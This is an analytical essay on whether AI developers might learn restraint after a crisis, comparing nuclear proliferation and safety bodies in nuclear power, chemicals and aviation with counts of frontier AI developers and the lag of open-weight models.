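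In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that every country able to make an atomic bomb had done so. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. McNamara had just given him a list of eight that might have it within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight eventually built it, but only China and Israel did so within the ten years. After India's test in 1974, the US Central Intelligence Agency named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build the bomb. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave up its six.

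Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear states mainly to choice. At least a dozen countries, including Sweden, Canada and Australia, seriously considered or pursued the bomb from the 1950s on, and most decided it was not worth it. Other governments worked hard to influence those decisions.

The cost was high partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make. A simple bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the type a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes a large, specialised plant. Plutonium comes from spent reactor fuel, which another kind of plant must process. Controlling those plants and the equipment that goes into them therefore controls nearly every route to a weapon.

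Inspections made the material harder to divert. The IAEA checks what countries declare, but the basic agreements gave it little power to look beyond those declarations. In the early 1990s it learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had hidden an entire weapons programme. It then drew up a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which 140 states had accepted by Robichaud's count. A country that wants a bomb can still get close to one legally, because the NPT allows countries to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes.

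India's test prompted a similar tightening of trade. India had made its plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. In response, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines on sensitive exports. They also agreed on a list of items that a buyer could have only under IAEA inspection. NPT membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. A few exporters learned from one alarming event, and their response restricted dozens of buyers who had not necessarily learned anything.

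Security guarantees lowered the value of having a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without one, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Building a bomb could also be dangerous. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary, a study by Sobek, Foster and Robison found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a weapon. The risk drops sharply once the state has a weapon, but not below the level for states that never tried to get one.

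#### Did the others learn, or only go along?

Supply controls, alliances and threats all suggest that the non-nuclear states held back under pressure, much of it from the superpowers.

Latin America offers evidence for the opposite view. In April 1963, six months after the Cuban crisis, the presidents of five Latin American countries proposed keeping nuclear weapons out of the region. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans them there, opened for signature in 1967, and all 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed. Most of them had taken no part in the crisis, so this is probably the best example of many governments learning together from someone else's near-disaster. The treaty also let neighbours reassure one another that none was building a bomb. But Argentina and Brazil, the two countries in the region best able to build one, kept up sensitive nuclear programmes for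 years and did not fully join until 1994.

A fair reading is that a few powerful governments learned from crises and made the bomb harder for others to get, and that many other states then found restraint easy. Most of those states had no bomb to give up, whereas an AI firm asked to stop would be giving up its main business.

### A. Q. Khan's network

The system's worst failure came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan used the designs for its own bomb. According to *Overcoming Pakistan’s Nuclear Dangers*, Khan then transferred enrichment equipment and know-how to North Korea, Iran and Libya, and tried to sell them to Iraq. Western governments exposed his network in 2003 and 2004.

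The case shows that a new nuclear state is a possible supplier as well as another government that has to learn. The older powers' restraint could not stop sales from Pakistan. Yet only one of the four countries on the list, North Korea, has nuclear weapons, and outside experts generally believe it used plutonium in its first test. Libya gave up its programme in 2003. The buyers still had to build, hide and run large plants, so the choke point kept working to some extent after the designs leaked. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model has the finished product and needs only the hardware to run it.

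Pakistan also learned from the scandal. Khan and Jacobs report that it moved even more strongly towards tight control of its nuclear establishment. It did so only after the scandal had damaged its reputation, when its customers already had the technology.

### Whether the lessons last

Musharraf left office in 2008. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India fired missiles at targets inside Pakistan. For four days the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and artillery, and both struck air bases. President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May and took credit for it, though India denied that he had mediated.

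Both sides still showed some caution. Neither used nuclear weapons or launched a ground invasion, and the fighting was short. But India's responses to attacks have escalated. In 2002 it mobilised for ten months without invading. In 2016 it sent soldiers on a raid across the line that divides Kashmir, and in 2019 it bombed a site in Pakistan itself. Four days of strikes on air bases went further than any of these. Khan and Jacobs say India learned from Kargil that a limited war is possible, and the trend fits that lesson better than it fits a lasting fear of coming close to nuclear war.

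Cohen expects a leader's successors to be similarly cautious because they will probably have experienced the fear too. That becomes less likely as decades pass. No one who led a government in 1962 is still in power, and since 2022 Russian officials have repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The United States had left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. The hotline, the 1963 test ban and the NPT are still in force. The agreements that have lasted are mostly those that did little to restrict the superpowers' competition with each other, while the limits on that competition lapsed when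 relations got worse. AI developers might likewise abandon limits that seriously restricted their competition, even if they had adopted them after a severe crisis.

### Nine cases and a good deal of luck

Nine states is a small sample, and for most of them the link between fear and caution is unclear. In all three of Cohen's good cases, the leader became more careful. But if each leader had only a 37% chance of learning, all three would still have learned about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so the cases cannot rule out odds that poor. Such odds would be disastrous for a large group of AI developers.

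The 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are also weaker evidence of low risk than they seem. Even if the chance of nuclear war were 3.6% every year, the world would have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 81 years without one.

Learning from crises is dangerous if every new actor needs its own. Suppose each crisis has a 1 in 50 chance of ending in catastrophe, as McNamara judged for Cuba at the time. The chance of surviving three is then 94%, of surviving nine 83%, and of surviving thirty 55%. At one in three, the low end of Kennedy's estimate, the chance of surviving three is only 30%. Kennedy's figure was a guess, and the crises of 1969 and 2002 may have been less dangerous than Cuba. But McNamara rated the risk much higher after learning in the 1990s that Soviet nuclear weapons had already reached the island.

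Historians can study only the crises that people survived, so the record would look encouraging even if the odds had been bad.

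## Industries in which many firms had to learn from a disaster

Most AI developers are private firms, and firms learn under different pressures than governments do. A regulator can close them, and an accident at one can drive customers away from the others. Civil nuclear power, chemicals and commercial aviation all had disasters that alarmed the whole industry. The industries differ in how many firms had to respond and in what happened to the firms that did not.

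### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 released little radiation, but it hurt companies that had nothing to do with the plant. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite a study that found that electric utilities in general lost market value. They also note that nearly thirty years later American regulators had still not approved a new nuclear plant.

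The utilities responded within the year by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at one another's plants. The whole industry's reputation depended on its least safe plant. INPO's founding chairman said that an accident at any American plant would affect them all, and that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The title of the standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, echoes his remark.

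INPO sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plants, and the chief executives learn one another's grades in private. In Claims Journal (2010), executives involved with INPO recommended this kind of peer criticism to oil companies.

A weak plant also has to worry about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government body that licenses every American reactor and can shut one down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO had twice passed findings to the NRC, which then inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down.

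Insurance adds a financial penalty. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. If the damage from an accident exceeds the first layer of insurance, American law also requires every operator to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each utility can therefore lose money because of another's carelessness.

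Every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and none has had another meltdown. The head of the NRC told Camacho that INPO's reviews are far more intrusive than the NRC's own. A 1998 MIT study credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because the utilities all joined at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules in the same years. Luck also helped. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, owned by an INPO member, found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

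The utilities were also easy for INPO to organise. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* counted only 26 of them, operating at 66 sites. Most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so they competed little, and a utility lost nothing by telling another how to avoid an accident.

That is now changing. Dozens of companies, many of them founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States. American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) quotes an INPO executive as saying that a fair number of newcomers have joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Camacho counts 11 reactor vendors in it, including long-established ones such as Westinghouse, but only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined. A former NRC official told Camacho that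 newcomers have not seen the benefits of INPO and are more likely to regard it as red tape. The NRC plans fewer inspections of power plants, and its chair justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The start-ups are probably a better guide than the utilities of 1979 to how a new AI developer would behave, because the start-ups have never been through an accident together.

#### Chernobyl and Fukushima

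After the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989 to spread peer review to other countries. Nearly every operator of a commercial reactor belongs to WANO, but no global regulator backs it. Governments review one another's safety reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* is the American submission for the April 2026 meeting. The convention sets no penalties for countries that do badly.

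The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, was a member of the World Association of Nuclear Operators. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, while the plant was designed to withstand about 6. TEPCO asked for more study and did not build higher defences. In March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

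WANO's reviewers had looked much more at how staff ran their plants than at whether a plant's design could withstand a flood. Japan's regulator did not make up for this, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2012 that the regulator had colluded with the companies it supervised. WANO later extended its reviews to design and emergency planning, and the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing all power.

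The Fukushima accident damaged the nuclear industry in other countries. Camacho notes that it ended hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and spurred Germany to give up nuclear power. Operators in those countries depended on TEPCO to prevent such an accident, but they had no means of making it build a higher seawall.

### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt.

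Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members assessed their own progress, and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a company for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because American competition law often prevents firms in an industry from punishing one another.

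King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other firms, using government records from 1987 to 1996 of toxic emissions at 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

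Members did not improve faster than non-members. In one type of analysis they improved more slowly. In another, which controls for fixed differences between firms, membership had no significant effect, though this test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox think some companies used the programme as cover.

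The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, firms outside Responsible Care began cutting faster, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. A 1986 law, which Congress passed partly in response to Bhopal, probably also influenced the cuts by making members' and non-members' plants report their toxic emissions to the public.

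Later studies agree about pollution but not about accidents. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise King and Lenox for not adequately accounting for firms' choice of whether to join. They tried to correct for this in their own analysis of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and they too found no reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants.

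Yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69.3%. A second method, which matches members with similar non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, or about 15% from the same starting point. Both methods find that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A plausible reason the results differ from those for pollution is that an explosion damages the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

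Outside inspection did not obviously help. King and Lenox had hoped that it would let the association punish poor performers, and Responsible Care required certification by independent auditors from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined records from 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect of certification on the frequency or severity of accidents.

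The programme did limit how much a chemical accident at one company hurt the share prices of others. Barnett and King found that this harm was greater after Bhopal than before it, and that it shrank once Responsible Care began. It shrank because accidents at member firms did less damage to the whole industry, including non-members. Barnett and King think members had become better at communicating with the public and officials, whatever their safety record.

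This is a warning for AI, because an industry that fears for its shared reputation can protect it by becoming safer or by getting better at explaining accidents, and explaining them is often cheaper.

### Commercial aviation

Aviation has far more actors than nuclear power, with hundreds of airlines spread across nearly every country. It has learned from a long series of crashes, none on the scale of Bhopal.

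Under an international agreement of 1944, the country where an airliner crashes must investigate the crash. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part, and the purpose is to prevent another crash rather than to assign blame. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes a warning from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, that delays in investigations are holding back safety improvements.

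Firms can learn from reports of near misses without waiting for a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system that covers all airlines. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

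Regulators then turn some of these lessons into orders. If investigators find a dangerous fault in a type of aircraft, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, and airlines cannot legally fly the aircraft unless they comply. Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, so one directive can reach airlines all over the world. The European Union also bans unsafe carriers from its airspace, and the FAA stops airlines from adding routes to the United States if their home country's oversight is inadequate.

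Commercial flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. More recently, fatal accidents fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA's head, quoted in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024*. Better engines and navigation account for some of the improvement, so these figures do not measure the effect of learning alone.

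Eighty years of common rules have not made flying equally safe in every region. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, slightly worse than the five-year average. Connecting Travel reports a rate of 7.86 per million for Africa, about six times as high.

#### The 737 MAX

In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra pilot training. It had promised one customer a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time, and it had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

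The usual regulatory process worked quickly after the first MAX crash, but the response was too weak. Within ten days the FAA issued a directive that referred pilots to an existing procedure and did not mention the software. The FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault was not corrected, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

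China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and dozens of other countries followed before the United States did. Having many regulators helped, because each could protect its own airspace without waiting for the FAA, which had delegated much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing's own employees. The American grounding lasted 20 months. Airlines and regulators learned a great deal from the two crashes, but Boeing seems to have learned less. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it.

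### What the industries had in common, and what AI shares with them

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 26 American utilities; nearly all operators worldwide in WANO | About 1,500 American firms, 130 to 160 of them in Responsible Care | Hundreds of airlines, but few aircraft makers |
| Disaster | Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | Bhopal | A long series of crashes |
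| Who changed | All American utilities; others less evenly | Members handled accidents better; non-members cut pollution faster | Nearly everyone, at different speeds |
| Pressure on laggards | Peers, insurers and a regulator able to close plants | Mainly persuasion, plus public emissions data | Directives, groundings and route bans |
| Measured result | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, with no comparison group | No gain on pollution; fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount | Far fewer deaths per flight |

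The number of firms does not explain these results by itself. Aviation has many more actors than the American nuclear industry and learned at least as well, while Responsible Care had trouble with fewer than 200 members. Unlike nuclear power and aviation, Responsible Care had no one who could stop a firm from operating.

Offshore oil is a useful check because its companies also shared a reputation. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official American report on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes how BP failed to learn from its own accidents. Three serious failures at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 led to an official investigation, and BP promised to learn from them. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and an independent panel found that BP had repeated the mistakes of Grangemouth. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the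 Gulf of Mexico, killing 11. BP's injury and spill rates had meanwhile fallen by about 75% in a decade. It had learned to prevent common, easily counted injuries much better than explosions. An AI firm could similarly reduce the offensive or false answers it sees every day and learn little about a rare loss of control.

The commission proposed an industry safety body modelled on INPO, but only alongside strong government regulation. World Nuclear News points out that the model would be hard to transfer to oil because the nuclear industry has few owners and sites.

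AI firms have a *shared reputation* to some extent, since much of the public probably does not distinguish one company's chatbot from another's. But they also compete for the same customers, which nuclear utilities mostly did not, so a rival's accident may bring them business as well as suspicion. Trout thinks that young, venture-backed firms are also prone to overconfidence, and that developers would not form the kind of specialised insurer he recommends unless governments intervened. Open-weight developers share a reputation less closely. When someone alters a published model and misuses it, investigators may never identify the model. A developer may also care little about opinion in the country where the harm occurred if its customers and regulators are elsewhere.

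AI firms mostly lack *a regulator behind the voluntary scheme*. American developers need no licence to train a model, and the White House accord is voluntary. The accord's outside audits resemble a reform of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, that produced no measurable gain. A government could still give itself the power to order firms that keep their models on their own computers to withdraw them, much as regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. It could punish a developer that publishes its model's weights, or forbid the developer's next release, but it could not withdraw a model already published.

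Aviation's greatest advantage over AI is that its failures are visible. Nobody can hide an airliner crash, and investigators can usually find the wreckage. An AI firm may be the only one to know that its model behaved dangerously in a test, and may have commercial reasons to say nothing. Compulsory reporting would help, as it did with toxic emissions. Anyone can examine open-weight models for flaws, unlike private models, but nobody keeps central records of how people use them.

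INPO's task was manageable because nobody could run a reactor without a licence and the members knew who the others were. The few firms at the frontier of AI could form a similar group, but the example of the reactor start-ups suggests that newcomers will not automatically join. Once a model's weights are published, the group can no longer be closed, because it would also need to influence everyone who downloads and alters the model.

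Some firms in each of these industries failed to learn. TEPCO, BP and Boeing all had disasters despite many earlier warnings, and the worst airlines are still much more dangerous than the best. These failures did not undo other firms' progress, because a crash at one airline does not cause crashes at others. If one careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone, even a safety record as good as aviation's would not be enough.

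Society survived all of these disasters, even Bhopal, where thousands died, so regulators could hold inquiries, rewrite the rules and see whether the next accident was less severe. Aviation became safe through hundreds of crashes, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash. AI developers can learn in this way only from failures that stay small. Reports of near misses, like the one that United's pilots made and TWA's pilots never saw, would therefore matter even more for AI than for aviation.

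## How many organisations can build advanced AI, and how fast others catch up

There is no official list of AI developers like those regulators keep of reactor operators. Counts range from four to more than twenty, mostly because people count different things.

### Counting developers

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines models' results on many standard tests, or *benchmarks*, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its May 2026 table lists each model's developer, country, release date and score, and for some models an estimate of the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

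Most of the counts below come from sorting Epoch AI's table in different ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides another, the number of companies that published or updated a plan in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models.

| What is counted | Developers | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model within 5 points of the top score, May 2026 | 4 (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta) | 1 | Epoch AI |
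| Best model at least level with GPT-5.1, released six months earlier | At least 7 (also Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai) | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Estimated to have trained a model with 10²⁵ operations or more | At least 4 (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba) | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Estimated to have trained a model with 10²⁴ operations or more | At least 10 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Published or updated a frontier safety plan in 2025 | 12 | | Bengio and colleagues |
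| Has any language model in the table, old or new | More than 20 | At least 5 | Epoch AI |

The count of seven developers within about six months of the frontier is a minimum, because DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, had no score yet for its newest model. By December 2026 Amazon belonged on the list too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. France may now be the third country on the list, since the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in November. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* makes a stronger claim than its main example supports. In that example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark.

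A list of leading AI developers based on the computing power used in training differs from one based on test scores. Google is missing from the list of developers that have trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations only because Epoch AI has no estimate for its recent Gemini models. Moonshot and Z.ai are missing because their largest estimated training runs took about 6 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, yet both were within about six months of the frontier. A rule that applied only above 10²⁵ operations could therefore miss developers close behind the leaders. Many of the estimates are rough, and Epoch AI labels those for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 speculative. The older, often repeated figure of more than 30 models trained at GPT-4's scale by June 2025 is a count of models, not developers, and the largest companies had trained several each.

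Public scores also leave out models that developers keep private. If one company has a much better private model, the frontier has one developer rather than four, and outsiders cannot tell.

### Which count matters for which danger

For loss of control, the relevant actors are the developers likely to build the most capable systems first, about four in May 2026. If each has a 95% chance of learning restraint and they learn independently, the chance that all four learn it is about 81%.

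Near-frontier developers matter for competition because a leader that pauses for six months could lose its place to any of them. There would be a 70% chance that all seven learn, and a 54% chance that all twelve do.

Once someone publishes a dangerous model, everyone who can download and run it could misuse it. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese news article from 2026, says the industry analyst firm RedMonk found that 51% of the 96 models it tracked were open in some form. The article also cites a report that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's figures exclude businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

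For a common rule, counting governments is more useful than counting developers. In May 2026 all seven developers known to be near the frontier were under the authority of the United States or China, the two powers that Kissinger and Allison counted in 2023. Neither government has authority over everyone who has already downloaded a Chinese or American model.

The longest list has more than 20 organisations, including university groups and companies whose last model in the table is several years old. Few of them could cause a catastrophe alone. They matter more for harms that add up, such as fraud.

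### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated how far open-weight models trailed the leading model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index.

The estimated lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "clearly better". Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, and greater uncertainty in the scores makes it easier to pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher best-estimate score, the lag rose to six months.

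Epoch AI gives two reasons why even its stricter figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their best models. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need ten years of experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In one of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks,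 which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

These results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months that the institute measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and the simulated networks have no defenders. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag on these tests. Epoch AI's estimate, by contrast, is too short because of the problems it describes. The institute warns against applying its results to other skills.

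Other tests of hacking ability mostly give a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks in October 2026 and found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that the British and American institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

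| Source | Skills compared | Date | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Many | 3 December 2026 | 93 days, or 177 for the best American one |

Some of the disagreement comes from which dates people use to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, by Raschka's measure, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. AISI compares release dates, so it leaves out this waiting time. Epoch AI includes it by averaging the lag over every day.

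#### Why the lag is a poor forecast

These estimates all measure how old a leading model was when an open-weight model matched it, not how long it will take to match today's leader. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, level with an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. As yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best closed model had already reached 60.

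Others can take much longer to catch up after a large jump. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released a capable "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, only four months after OpenAI released its first. In April 2026 AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match these two as quickly. Anthropic expects many other companies to have models in Mythos's class within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

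The lag also differs between closely related skills. In tests reported by Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known security flaws, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks. A security executive made the same distinction to SC Media about GLM-5.2 and Mythos, and said no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing attacks.

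A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Even the longer estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones are shorter than the eight months the United States and the Soviet Union took to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. If an accident revealed a new danger in a leading AI model, open-weight models might reach a similar level before governments had agreed on a response.

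### When frontier ability reaches a home computer

The largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own, and @IT describes running Kimi K3 on one's own equipment as unrealistic. But in August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. This is the newest general estimate, and it predates every model of 2026. It is also based on average benchmark performance, and small models may do less well on long tasks.

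Some developers now release a large and a small model together. Alibaba published a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence, but the licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version restricts commercial use.

People can also rent the hardware. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the least capable of these models, but an attacker can afford many more attempts with it.

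### What adds developers

The most important cause is that reaching any given level of ability takes less computing power over time. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the amount needed halves about every 8.4 months as researchers find better methods, though the uncertainty is wide, from 5.3 to 13 months. Two models in Epoch AI's table fit the estimate well. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about one-sixth of the computing power of GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, and scored 133 to GPT-4's 126. Even ignoring the higher score, that is a halving about every eight months.

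Chips are also getting cheaper. Kembery cites another projection in which the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Better methods at the rate above would account for a factor of about 140. On this projection, by 2029 someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car. Kembery warns that progress may reach a ceiling, and that companies may see less profit in small models as large ones improve.

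Published research spreads these savings. Scientists have described how to store a model's weights with less precision, remove the least useful weights, or train a small model on carefully chosen material. DeepSeek published an account of its method and the weights of its reasoning model, so later developers could start from both. Even when a leader keeps its method secret, rivals learn from the product's release that the goal is reachable.

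Developers can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is known as *distillation*. This saves them much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. American companies accuse Chinese rivals of distillation on a large scale. According to @IT, their complaints rest on terms of service rather than copyright because lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers a model's weights.

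Distillation may not pass on all of a leading model's abilities. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 is weak at producing cyberattacks. If the leading model refuses to write them, a follower can learn little about them from its answers. This would also explain why open-weight models trail further on hacking than on general benchmarks, though nobody has shown that it does. A follower that relies on distillation would slow down if the leaders did, unlike one that can make the same advances itself.

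Other developers save the most work when a model's weights are released or stolen. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Most releases are deliberate, and developers sometimes change their policies. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and then released a model's weights again in 2025. Meta, long the leading American publisher of weights, kept its 2026 model Muse Spark closed. Keeping a new model closed does not withdraw the weights of earlier models that were already released.

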